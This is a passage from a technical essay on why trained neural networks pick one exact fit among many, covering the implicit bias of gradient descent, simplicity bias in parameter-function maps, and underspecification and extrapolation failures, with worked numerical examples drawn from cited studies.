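The parameters then grow without limit, and their direction converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. The theorem's guarantee about this limit is weaker than in the linear case, because a direction can satisfy those conditions without having the largest margin, even among nearby directions. The margin is also measured relative to the size of the network's parameters, so a large margin need not place the boundary far from the examples in input space.

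Many networks fall outside these conditions. The nine-parameter XOR network has a bias on its output unit, so scaling its parameters by a factor *a* does not scale its output by a fixed power of *a*. Vardi describes the implicit bias of such networks as poorly understood.

### Wide networks and splines

Regression with activation functions is harder to analyse, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) shows precisely which curve a very wide network with one hidden layer fits through its training points.

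The proof reduces the network to a linear model. Suppose the network has one input and n hidden ReLU units, with output weights that start at a size of about 1/√n. The output then responds weakly to each weight or bias in the hidden layer and much more strongly to each output weight. When n is large, training moves the output weights and leaves the hidden layer almost where it started. The output is then effectively a weighted sum of fixed functions, so by the nearest-fit proof, training finds the exact fit with the smallest total squared change in the output weights.

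What that means for the curve follows from the shape of a ReLU unit. Each unit has a bend at one input value, and its output weight determines how much the slope of the curve changes there. With thousands of bends close together, the sum of squared weight changes becomes an integral of the squared second derivative. The trained network therefore approximates the curve that passes through all the training points while keeping

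∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx

as small as possible, where f₀ is the network's function before training. The function ζ depends on the random distribution from which the hidden weights and biases start, and it is large where many units bend.

The solution is the natural cubic spline if the network starts at the zero function and ζ is constant over the range of the data, as it is for suitable uniform distributions. This spline is the smooth curve, made of cubic pieces, that a thin strip forms when bent through the points. Other distributions give other curves. With standard normal weights and biases, the penalty for bending the curve is 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0, so the curve bends more near zero.

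The theorem requires a large enough network width n and small enough training steps. Strictly, it also requires subtracting a suitable straight line from the targets first, although Jin and Montúfar argue that it holds approximately without this adjustment. The gap between the network and the ideal curve shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a network four times as wide has about half the gap. The functions that training can produce form a family with roughly as many dimensions as there are training examples, however many parameters the network has.

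A preference for smooth functions can conflict with what the designer wants. For example, the intended function might be |x|, with training points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A network can compute |x| with two hidden units, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The natural cubic spline through the points is 1.5x² − 0.5x³ for x between 0 and 1, which gives about 0.31 at x = 0.5 instead of 0.5. The spline minimises the integral of the squared second derivative, which is infinite for |x| because of its sharp corner.

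Jin and Montúfar contrast their result with one by Savarese and others on infinitely wide networks trained with a penalty on squared weights. Those networks minimise the integral of |g″| instead of the integral of |g″|². For the same three points, the integral of |g″| is 2 for |x| and 3 for the cubic spline. No exact fit has a value below 2, and |x| is the only one that attains 2 between −1 and 1, so the penalty would recover the intended function.

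For two or more inputs, Jin and Montúfar give a similar formula for wide networks. It applies when the hidden weights start evenly spread over directions, the biases start uniformly spread over a wide enough interval, and the network's output starts at zero. The trained output is then a constant plus a linear term plus a sum of terms λj·|x − xj|³, one for each training input xj. Applied to the four corners of the XOR square, the formula gives a smooth function that equals 0.5 at the centre, where the intended function |x1 − x2| equals 0 and the alternative fits examined earlier equal 1. At (0.75, 0.75), the formula gives 0.35, while the intended output is again 0.

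### Small networks

A network with two hidden units does not behave like this, because its hidden-layer weights change a great deal during training. There is much less theory for that case. The usual approach is to look for a function R such that training returns the exact fit with the smallest value of R(w). Vardi reports that this can fail even for a single unit. If the unit applies a strictly increasing function to w·x, training ends at the exact fit nearest to the starting weights, as in linear regression. If the unit applies ReLU, no useful R exists, because any R that gave the right answer on every dataset, for training from zero, would have to take the same value at all non-zero weights.

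Part of the difficulty is that a ReLU unit receives no gradient from an example on which its output is zero. An example can affect the weights early in training and then stop affecting them, so the final fit depends on the order of events during training. Still, if gradient flow reaches an exact fit, the norm of its weights is at most twice that of the minimum-norm fit. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Vardi cites a proof that training minimises the sum of squared parameters when the training inputs are perpendicular to each other and the initial weights meet certain conditions.

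Real training also takes steps of finite size, which can rule out some of the fits. Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a fit where the largest curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η. In the model with w1 = u1·v1 and w2 = u2·v2, the largest curvature at a non-negative exact fit is at least 10 + 4·w2. This lower bound is 20 for (0, 2.5), 18 for (1, 2) and 10 for (5, 0). With a step size of 0.15 the limit is 13.3, so only fits with w2 below about 0.83 can be stable. Here a larger step favours the intended weights, though it doesn't guarantee that training finds them. Weight decay and noise in the training targets can shift the parameters further after the network has fitted its examples.

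Despite recent work, a gap remains between these cases and ordinary networks. Zhao's July 2026 monograph still lists it as an open problem to find rules that predict the outcome for a given architecture and hold when training details change. Many existing theorems identify the fit that training reaches only by assuming that it reaches zero error. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter can both change the path training takes.

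### From a regular fit to the intended one

The theorems show that training selects a fit that is short, sparse, smooth or far from the boundary. For a designer, the question is whether that fit is also the intended one. In the two-weight case it is not:

| Training procedure | Final weights | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained directly, from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Weights trained directly, from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
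| Products of factors, from near zero | near (0, 2.5) | near 0 |
| Intended function | (5, 0) | 5 |

The product rule's tendency suits the intended function best, since it favours fits that use few inputs and the intended function uses only one. But it picks the wrong input because x2 is larger than x1 in the only training example.

Which function the optimiser picks depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose someone records the second input in units ten times as large, so that the example becomes (1, 0.2). Now x1 is the larger number, and training the products from near zero approaches 5·x1, the intended function. Training the weights directly from zero gives an output of 4.81 at (1, 0), up from 1. The information in the example and the algorithm are unchanged. An optimiser can only be biased towards functions that are small or simple in the coordinates it is given, so the designer has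 to choose coordinates in which the intended function is small or simple.

When that choice is right, the benefit can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs and the intended function uses five of them. Zhao cites the theory of compressed sensing, which shows that minimising the sum of absolute weights can recover k non-zero weights out of m from roughly k·log(m/k) random examples. For k = 5 and m = 1,000, that is about 26 examples, times a modest constant. The minimum-norm fit does far worse. With 100 random examples it keeps, on average, only a tenth of the squared length of the intended weights. A suitable parameterisation with small initial weights (and the usual device for allowing negative weights) can therefore recover the intended function here from far fewer examples than parameters. The guarantee requires examples that vary in enough independent ways, so a single example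 is not enough.

More data also generally helps. Bartlett and colleagues point out that if the targets contain no noise and the intended function belongs to the class being searched, then the exact fit of lowest complexity has an error on new examples that tends to zero as the sample grows. This is a reason for optimism, but the result concerns new examples from the same source. If that source only produces multiples of (1, 2), the result does not limit the error at (1, 0).

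It is also unclear how much of real networks' success the optimiser explains. Good results after training don't show that the optimiser was responsible, since networks drawn at random until one fits the data might generalise as well. The known guarantees based on margins may also be too loose to explain good results from training sets of realistic size, as Vardi acknowledges. The optimiser's preference can also be harmful. Neural networks are easy to fool with tiny changes to their inputs, and gradient methods tend to find such fragile networks even in cases where robust ones exist. Vardi treats this fragility as a possible consequence of the same implicit bias that is thought to explain why networks generalise.

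## The view that the architecture favours simple functions

The network's architecture may be the main reason training favours some exact fits over others. Suppose someone repeatedly draws all the parameters at random and keeps only the draws that fit the training examples. If simple functions come up far more often than complex ones, most of the networks kept will compute something simple. Any optimiser that searches the same parameter space would then tend to end at a simple function, because simple functions occupy most of that space.

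Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argue for this view in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They accept that stochastic gradient descent may help a little, but they look elsewhere for the main cause of good generalisation because networks also generalise well after training by other methods, including some that use no gradients.

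The volume of a function is the share of random parameter draws that produce it, which depends on the distribution used for the draws. The idea works best for classifiers, where a small change in the parameters usually leaves every label unchanged. In the two-weight model, the exact fits form a line, which has no area, so a random draw would never land on it.

### The volumes in a single threshold unit

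A threshold unit outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two binary inputs, all except XOR and its complement. To compute XOR, b + w1 and b + w2 must be positive, while b and b + w1 + w2 must not be. This is impossible because both pairs have the same sum, 2b + w1 + w2. The complement fails for the same reason.

If w1, w2 and b are independent standard normal variables, one can calculate the volumes exactly from the angles between four planes, one for each input. The middle column of the table gives the results for inputs coded as 0 and 1, and the right-hand column gives them for inputs coded as −1 and 1.

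| Functions | Volume of each, inputs 0 and 1 | Volume of each, inputs −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1 | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| x1, x2, NOT x1, NOT x2 | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| OR, NOR | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| x1 AND NOT x2, x2 AND NOT x1, and their complements | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| AND, NAND | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| XOR and its complement | 0 | 0 |

With inputs of 0 and 1, the two constant functions take up more than half of the parameter space. AND takes up about a third as much of it as OR, although swapping the roles of 0 and 1 turns AND into OR. Recoding the inputs removes that difference, even though the unit can compute the same 14 functions with either coding.

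Now suppose the intended function is AND and the training examples are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with targets 0, 0 and 1. Only AND and x1 fit these examples. A random fit computes x1 about 77% of the time, or 71% with the other coding, so here the unintended function has the larger volume.

### Random networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated volumes by drawing up to 10¹⁰ parameter settings at random and counting how often each function appeared. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output, with about 2,000 parameters in total. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. If all functions had equal volumes, even one repeat would have been extremely unlikely, but some functions appeared again and again.

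The volume of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7·r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. On this curve, the most common function has a volume of about 1%, and the volumes span about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10¹⁰ draws can cover only about ten of those orders, so the rest of the curve is extrapolated. Normal and uniform distributions of several widths gave nearly the same curve.

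To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string of bits in a fixed order. They applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which roughly counts the new patterns encountered while reading the string. All functions with large volumes had low complexity. Volume also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, and with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input.

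They explain the pattern with an inequality from algorithmic information theory:

volume of f ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b).

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that produces f. No algorithm can compute this length exactly. The constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on f.

Anyone who knows the architecture and the sampling rule could, in principle, list the functions from most to least common. A function with a volume of 1/1,000 must be among the first 1,000 on this list, so its position identifies it in about ten bits. By this coding argument, every common function has a short description, provided that the architecture itself is easy to describe.

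The inequality limits the volume of complex functions but doesn't guarantee any volume to simple ones. XOR, for example, takes only a few words to describe but has zero volume in a threshold unit. Valle Pérez and colleagues also acknowledge that the inequality doesn't prove that a network is biased, but they reply that a function obtained from a random draw usually has a volume close to the upper limit. The particular function a designer wants may still have a volume far below that limit.

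Volume also leads to a guarantee about new data. Let P be the share of random draws that classify all m training examples correctly, and suppose that training selects among those draws in proportion to their volume. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error ε on new examples satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated P for networks trained on 10,000 images in two classes. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the bound on the error was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. On the harder CIFAR10 photographs, the bound was 48.5% and the error was 32.0%. The second bound is barely below the 50% error of random guessing, but the bounds rank the two tasks correctly. They assume that training behaves like random sampling, and experiments can test this by comparing random fits with trained ones.

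### Most of the volume is not simple

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found that a random network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. They drew 10⁸ parameter settings for a network with the same seven inputs, ten layers and 40 tanh units per hidden layer, then added up the volumes of all functions at each level. The totals were nearly equal because, although a simple function has a much larger volume than a complex one, there are far more complex functions. The number of functions grows like 2^K with complexity K, while the volume of each falls like 2^(−K), so the two effects cancel.

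The curve that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted similarly assigns half of the total volume to the 2⁶⁴ most common functions.

A function unrelated to the intended one matches m binary training labels with a probability of about 2^(−m), so all such functions together keep about 2^(−m) of the total volume. The intended function keeps its whole volume, p, so it outweighs the unrelated functions once m is well above log₂(1/p). Functions that differ from it on only a few inputs take more examples to rule out, but they also make few mistakes. For AND in the threshold unit, log₂(1/p) is about 6, but the truth table has only four rows, so m cannot get that high. For a function with a large volume in the seven-input network, a small part of the table may be enough.

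This depends on the strength of the bias. If volumes fell like 2^(−0.9·K) instead, functions with 100 more bits of complexity would have about 1,000 times as much volume in total. Mingard and colleagues tested a weaker bias by increasing the spread of the random weights in tanh networks, which reduces the preference for simple functions. Increasing the spread makes little difference in ReLU networks. When they raised the standard deviation from 1 to 8, the simplest functions still had, by their estimate, about 10²⁵ times the average volume, but most of the total volume now belonged to complex functions.

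They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts, until the networks made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the intended function was simple, the networks with the wider spread did much worse. This comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation between volume and simplicity, because the architecture, data and training method stayed the same. It does not isolate volume completely, since a wider spread also changes where gradient descent starts and how it moves.

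### When a narrow network could have produced the labels

A theorem by Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, shows how volume can make up for a large number of parameters. It assumes that some narrow network gives the correct label for every input from the source of the data. Someone then draws the parameters of a wider network at random until it classifies all N training examples correctly. Let p be the probability that a single draw agrees with the narrow network on all inputs from the source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the wide network's error on new inputs is below ε if

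N > (ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε.

The search takes at most about 1/p draws on average, because any network that agrees with the narrow one will pass. In effect, it selects from a list of about 1/p random networks that does not depend on the training examples. A network with an error of at least ε passes N examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). It is unlikely that any such network on the list passes if e^(−εN) is well below p, which requires N to exceed ln(1/p)/ε.

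Next, we need to show that p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues let each weight take one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. Suppose that the wide network has d inputs, one layer of h hidden units, one output and no biases, and that the narrow network has h* hidden units. The wide network computes the same function as the narrow one if h* of its hidden units have the narrow network's weights and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes d·h* + h weights and lets the others take any values, so p is at least Q^(−(d·h* + h)).

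For example, let d = 100, h = 1,000, h* = 3 and Q = 16. The wide network has 101,000 weights, but only 1,300 of them need particular values. The formula requires about 36,000 examples for an error below 10% with 95% confidence, whereas a standard bound that counts all the weights would require about 2.8 million.

Most of those 1,300 weights are the zeros that switch off unused units, so the number of examples needed still grows with the width of the larger network. With 20 inputs, 100 hidden units and the same values of h* and Q, the network has 2,100 weights, and the formula requires about 4,500 examples. The theorem still holds for a network this small, but its guarantee doesn't cover cases where the weights outnumber the examples. For deeper networks, Buzaglo and colleagues reduce the number of zeros needed by giving each hidden unit a scaling factor, so that a single zero can switch the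 unit off.

A designer who has built a narrow network by hand knows that the main assumption holds, but nobody knows whether it holds for large image classifiers. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that their bound could account for the error of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs if a network one eighth as wide, with about 241,000 parameters, could produce the labels, but they cannot check whether such a network exists. The theorem is also limited to inputs from the same source as the training examples.

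The bias in these results comes from redundancy, which Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate with computer programs. Suppose every program is a string of C random bits and the computer ignores everything after the first END marker. A program of L bits, including the marker, has a volume of at least 2^(−L), because the remaining C − L bits don't matter. If we instead draw with equal probability from a list of valid programs without the unused bits, short programs are no longer favoured, although the available functions are the same. The seven-parameter network that Grigsby and colleagues analysed also had more redundancy when its function was simpler.

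Redundancy does not always help much. Buzaglo and colleagues also sampled linear networks in which each weight is a product of factors, on tasks where the intended function used only one input. Random fits with two or three factors per weight did little better than those with one, and only products of many more factors gave a clear improvement. The preference for few inputs in the earlier two-factor example therefore seems to come mainly from gradient descent starting at small weights, not from volume.

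### The choice of a simplicity measure

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out that description length depends on the language. Any preference among functions can count as a preference for simplicity if we choose a language that gives the preferred functions short descriptions. Mingard and colleagues reply that other complexity measures give similar results, which makes it unlikely that the finding is an accident of using Lempel-Ziv. But all these measures assign low complexity to regularities that people recognise, and, as with the recoded threshold unit, a function's volume can change while the function stays the same.

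Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a full explanation of generalisation needs a universal prior over programs. They start from the claim that data alone never favour one prediction over another. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. In arithmetic modulo 19, the rule f(x) = x fits, but so does f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which gives 9 at x = 0. Among all the functions that fit, every value at 0 is equally common. Past success with simple rules does not settle which rule to prefer, because expecting that success to continue is itself an extrapolation.

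They therefore start from Solomonoff induction, which weights predictions by how often random programs produce them. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate. In their version, the programs can also use all the information the learner already has, which makes the choice of language less important. They prove that a rival predictor can do much better only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. Its advantage is at most the amount of that information plus a constant.

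The argument establishes very little about small networks. When the function has only four or 128 possible inputs, the constant may be larger than the whole problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that universal priors can be distributed arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length. No computer can carry out the method exactly, so its relevance also depends on whether real networks approximate it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues as a possible mechanism, but leave open whether a preference for narrow networks extends to short programs in general. An earlier version of the seven-input study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), also left open whether the connection to Solomonoff induction is superficial or profound.

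### When the intended function is complex

However simplicity is measured, the bias towards it makes an intended function harder to learn if that function is complex for the architecture. In the seven-input experiments, even the networks with a strong preference for simplicity did poorly on very complex functions, and the function they found most often was typically simpler than the intended one. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that real tasks are usually structured, so the functions that networks learn badly may be rare in practice. That is reasonable to expect across many tasks, but a designer who intends one particular function still has to check whether it is simple for the architecture.

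*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues the opposite for hard problems, which are unlikely to have simple solutions. If a simple model appears to solve such a problem, it has probably found a shortcut, a superficial feature that correlates with the right answer in the training context but not elsewhere. The model may score well even on held-out data. The proposed remedy uses a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts. If this network can solve the task, the dataset may contain one.

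## The view that the data leave the function open, whatever selects it

Once a designer has chosen the architecture, the optimiser and the starting weights, training returns one function, which need not be the intended one. In the two-weight model, gradient descent from zero always returns (1, 2), although the designer wanted (5, 0). In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue that this is a common reason why trained models fail in use. The training examples don't show whether the selected function is the intended one, and held-out examples from the same source may not either.

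### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. In the journal version, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) add that the pipeline includes validation as well as training. The definition does not depend on the number of parameters, so even a model with two parameters can be underspecified. Baldi's chain of single-weight units is not underspecified despite its many spare parameters, because only one function fits the data.

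Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the designer's aim. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink helps to predict the labels in such data, so the most accurate predictor uses it, and retraining would probably produce the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, a predictor with the intended behaviour would score as well as any other, but nothing in the pipeline favours it over the other top-scoring predictors. Retraining with a different random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices) may therefore change how the network behaves in use.

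A small epidemic model shows how this can happen without a neural network. Let N be the size of the population, S the number of people who can still catch a disease and I the number infected. The model has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious:

rate of change of I = β·(I/N)·S − I/D.

Early in an epidemic, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S is close to N and I grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. For an epidemic that starts with very few infections, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD), which depends on the product of the two:

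| β | D | Early growth rate per day | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 40% |

D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from this model and fitted β and D to the early infections by gradient descent. The starting value of D determined which pair the search returned, and pairs that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Because S falls slightly from the first infection onwards, exact counts would in principle distinguish the pairs, but a little noise hides the difference.

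They also analysed a network with more parameters than training examples. It has one hidden layer, and its first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. Training changes only the output weights and returns the minimum-norm fit. As the network and the dataset grow together, two networks with different random first layers have the same error on new inputs from the training source, but their functions differ nearly as much as that error allows. For each network, some small, constant shift of the inputs roughly triples its error while hardly affecting the other network.

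### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

In one large case, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They tested all 50 networks on ordinary held-out photographs, on copies with strong artificial corruptions, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

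| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between networks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The spread on pixelated images was more than 20 times that on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones, so choosing the network with the best held-out score would not have found the most robust one. A larger model with much more prior training reached 86.2% on ordinary photographs. Its spread was smaller on pixelated images, at 0.8 points, but larger on images with altered contrast, at 1.9.

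The same thing happened with BERT, a language model. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions to judge how similar two sentences are. The correlation with human judgements was between 0.87 and 0.90 for every version. The versions differed much more in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

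More recently, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, found a similar spread in networks that look for tumours in images of stained tissue. They trained five networks, again with different seeds, on images from three hospitals. The probability that a network ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one was about 0.998 on new images from the same hospitals. At a hospital that had supplied no training images, it averaged 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.059. When the researchers converted all the images to one standard set of stain colours, the average at the new hospital rose to 0.984 and the standard deviation fell to 0.001. The results confirm that the original images left the networks' behaviour at a new hospital open, but also suggest that most of the ambiguity came from differences in stain colour, which the designers could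 remove.

### Functions that agree on a window

Aguilar and colleagues also prove a general limit on what training data can reveal. Suppose that all the inputs come from a limited range, called the window, and that one of two known functions produced the targets. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the two functions on the window, n the number of examples and σ the standard deviation of the noise in the targets. For any method of deciding between the functions from these examples, the probability of a correct decision, for whichever function is harder to identify, is at most

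Φ(√n·ε / (2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 54% for 100 examples, little better than tossing a coin, and 84% for 10,000. It applies to selection by training loss, held-out loss or cross-validation (which repeatedly holds out a different part of the data), because these methods all use examples from the window.

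This inequality comes from classical statistics and matters only when the noise is large compared with the gap. With a million examples, the limit in the same case is practically 100%. But no amount of data from the window can distinguish two functions that agree on it. Aguilar and colleagues use the pair 0 and r·ReLU(x − b), where b is the upper edge of the window. Both are zero on the window, and beyond it they diverge with slope r, which can be any number.

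Their main illustration uses the function sin(x) on the window from −π to π, without noise. The polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

stays within 0.007 of sin(x) on this window. Outside it, the polynomial reaches about 12 at 2π and nearly 800 at 3π, where sin(x) is zero both times.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on values of sin(x) from the window, then tested it between π and 3π. With x as the input, its average error, as a percentage of the target's average size, was 0.3% on the window and 155.9% outside it. A network of the same design that received sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. These two inputs turn every x into a point on a circle, and the training window covers the whole circle, so the test points fall within the region covered in training.

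The periodic inputs help only if the intended function is periodic. If the designer had wanted the polynomial, the same network would have had an error of 99.8% outside the window. The network that received x matched neither function there.

This example has no noise, so the limit proved by Aguilar and colleagues does not apply to it, and the window does contain some evidence. In 300 trials, they used cross-validation to choose between periodic inputs, two sets of powers of x, and x alone. It chose the periodic inputs in 81.3% of trials and powers of x in the rest. Validation on points just outside the window chose the periodic inputs every time.

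The network with the lower error on the window can even be the wrong choice. In another test, with periodic functions of four inputs, Aguilar and colleagues gave some networks periodic features whose frequency was 10% too low. On the window, these networks had about half the error of correctly designed ones (0.004 against 0.008), but outside it they had about 30 times the error.

### Fitting x² between −3 and 3

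Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with 64 hidden units to compute x² on inputs between −3 and 3, then tested them between −6 and 6. They used three activation functions, and all three networks fitted the training range almost exactly. Beyond that range, each network followed the shape of its activation function:

- A ReLU network continues in a straight line. If its slope at x = 3 is 6, it outputs 27 at x = 6, where the target is 36.
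- The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- The network with GELU units (a smooth relative of ReLU) stayed closest to x² in the test range, but it too became linear further out. At x = 200, a GELU network output about 1,100 where the target is 40,000.

This failure is partly a limit of the architecture, since no finite ReLU network computes x² on every input. Between −6 and 6, however, a ReLU network can follow x² as closely as we like, but the training data don't force it to. Adding a hidden unit that contributes c·ReLU(x − 3) leaves the output on the training range unchanged for every c, but changes the output at x = 6 by 3c. If the network otherwise continues in a straight line, its output at x = 6 is 36, as intended, when c = 3, and 0 when c = −9. Gradient descent can't find the right c, because the unit outputs zero at every training point and so gets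 no gradient. If the network starts with such a unit, c stays at its starting value unless something else, such as weight decay, changes it.

More data from the same range does not determine the function outside that range. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with 12 hidden ReLU units, using 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points. The error within the training range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the networks bent in better places. But the term c·ReLU(x − 3) is zero up to x = 3, so adding it to a network does not change the fit to points between −3 and 3, whether there are five or 150 of them.

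Networks can also extrapolate correctly. When Rocha and colleagues' intended function was |x|, a ReLU network trained on a range that included the corner had almost no error outside that range. The function |x| + c·ReLU(x − 3) would also have fitted the training data, so the network succeeded because the intended function matched the way ReLU networks usually extrapolate. Such a match requires the training range to include every bend in the intended function, so a network trained on three teeth of a 50-tooth sawtooth does not produce the other 47.

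### Learning determinants from 400 examples

In *A new Uncertainty Principle in Machine Learning*, Dolotin and Morozov (2026) trained a network on examples of the determinant of a 3×3 matrix, which is an exact formula in nine numbers. The trained network's outputs nearly matched the 400 training values but clearly did not match another 400 determinants. Training on the same data from different starting weights also led to different final parameters, and Dolotin and Morozov argue that the training samples alone give no formal reason to prefer any of these results.

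The different parameters are weak evidence by themselves, because they may differ only by a symmetry. The mismatch on new determinants is better evidence that the network had not learned the formula, although Dolotin and Morozov show it in a plot without giving an error figure. Although the training data had left the function open, an ordinary test on new examples was enough to expose the failure, which was not the case for the 50 image classifiers.

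### Walking through the set of fits

Experiments with random seeds only show the fits that training happens to reach. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, developed a way to explore other fits around a trained network, which they call the anchor. They choose a set of inputs and measure the average squared difference between the anchor's outputs and those of the altered network. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this measure, and its eigenvalues show how quickly the outputs change in different parameter directions. The method repeats four steps:

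1. Find the flat directions, where the curvature is below a small fraction of the largest curvature (between a ten-millionth and a thousandth, depending on the experiment). At the anchor, the directions with exactly zero curvature are the null directions for the chosen inputs.
2. Take a small step in a random combination of the flat directions.
3. Restore the outputs with a few steps of gradient descent on the difference from the anchor's outputs.
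4. If the difference is still too large, recompute the flat directions at the current parameters. Then take the next step.

The earlier model with output (w1² + w2²)·x shows why the third step is necessary. With the training example x = 1 and target 0.01, the exact fits form a circle of radius 0.1. At (0.1, 0), the flat direction is (0, 1). A step of 0.01 in that direction leads to (0.1, 0.01), slightly outside the circle, where the model outputs 0.0101. Gradient descent pulls the weights back to about (0.0995, 0.00995), where the flat direction has turned slightly. Repeating these steps can move the weights all the way round the circle, whereas continuing straight in the first flat direction would take them off it.

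Huang and colleagues can also steer the walk along the gradient of some other quantity, such as the difference between the network's internal activity and the anchor's, instead of choosing a random direction. They suppress the parts of that gradient that would change the outputs.

They applied the method to recurrent networks with 64 tanh units. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries its hidden state, here 64 numbers, from each step to the next. The task was to remember three binary values. Each of three input channels occasionally sent a new value, and the matching output had to keep the latest value until another arrived.

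The trained networks stored each of the eight combinations of three binary values as a fixed point, a hidden state that stays unchanged while no input arrives. The eight fixed points formed the corners of a cube. During the random walks, these fixed points disappeared. The hidden state of the altered network kept moving within one of eight separate regions, mostly in directions that did not affect the outputs. The task loss stayed below 0.01 throughout, and every network reached on the walks held the right values with an accuracy above 0.999.

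Some of the steered walks ended at less reliable networks. When Huang and colleagues steered towards a different arrangement of hidden states, the final network recovered less well after they disturbed its hidden state. When they steered towards different dynamics, the final network gradually lost its memory if the next input came much later than usual.

### A different mechanism or a different function

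Two networks can differ in their parameters, in how they compute an answer, or in the answer itself. When moving hidden states replaced the network's fixed points, its mechanism changed, but its outputs on ordinary sequences stayed almost the same. A designer who cares only about the input-output rule may have no reason to object to this change.

The failure over longer delays is a difference in function, because a long sequence without new values is a possible input. Disturbing the hidden state tests something else, because it leaves the input unchanged. Two networks could compute the same function and still respond differently to the disturbance.

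Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, make a similar distinction between parameters and functions in a study of about 500,000 networks. They asked how precisely one must know the starting weights to predict where training will end. In the two-weight model, an error of 0.01 in the starting weights changes the final weights by at most 0.01, but in other networks the outcome can depend on differences too small to control.

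Ly and Gong's smallest example is a network with two hidden tanh units and four weights, trained on eight examples with a large step size of 2.7. Training usually gave the two hidden units either the same weights or opposite weights. Starting points that led to different outcomes were closely mixed at every scale they examined. The probability that two starting points a small distance ε apart lead to different outcomes is proportional to about ε^0.08, so halving that probability requires making ε almost 6,000 times smaller.

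Here the parameters are much less predictable than the function. Sign flips are a symmetry of tanh networks, so a network can end up with either two opposite units or two identical units of the same size and still compute the same function.

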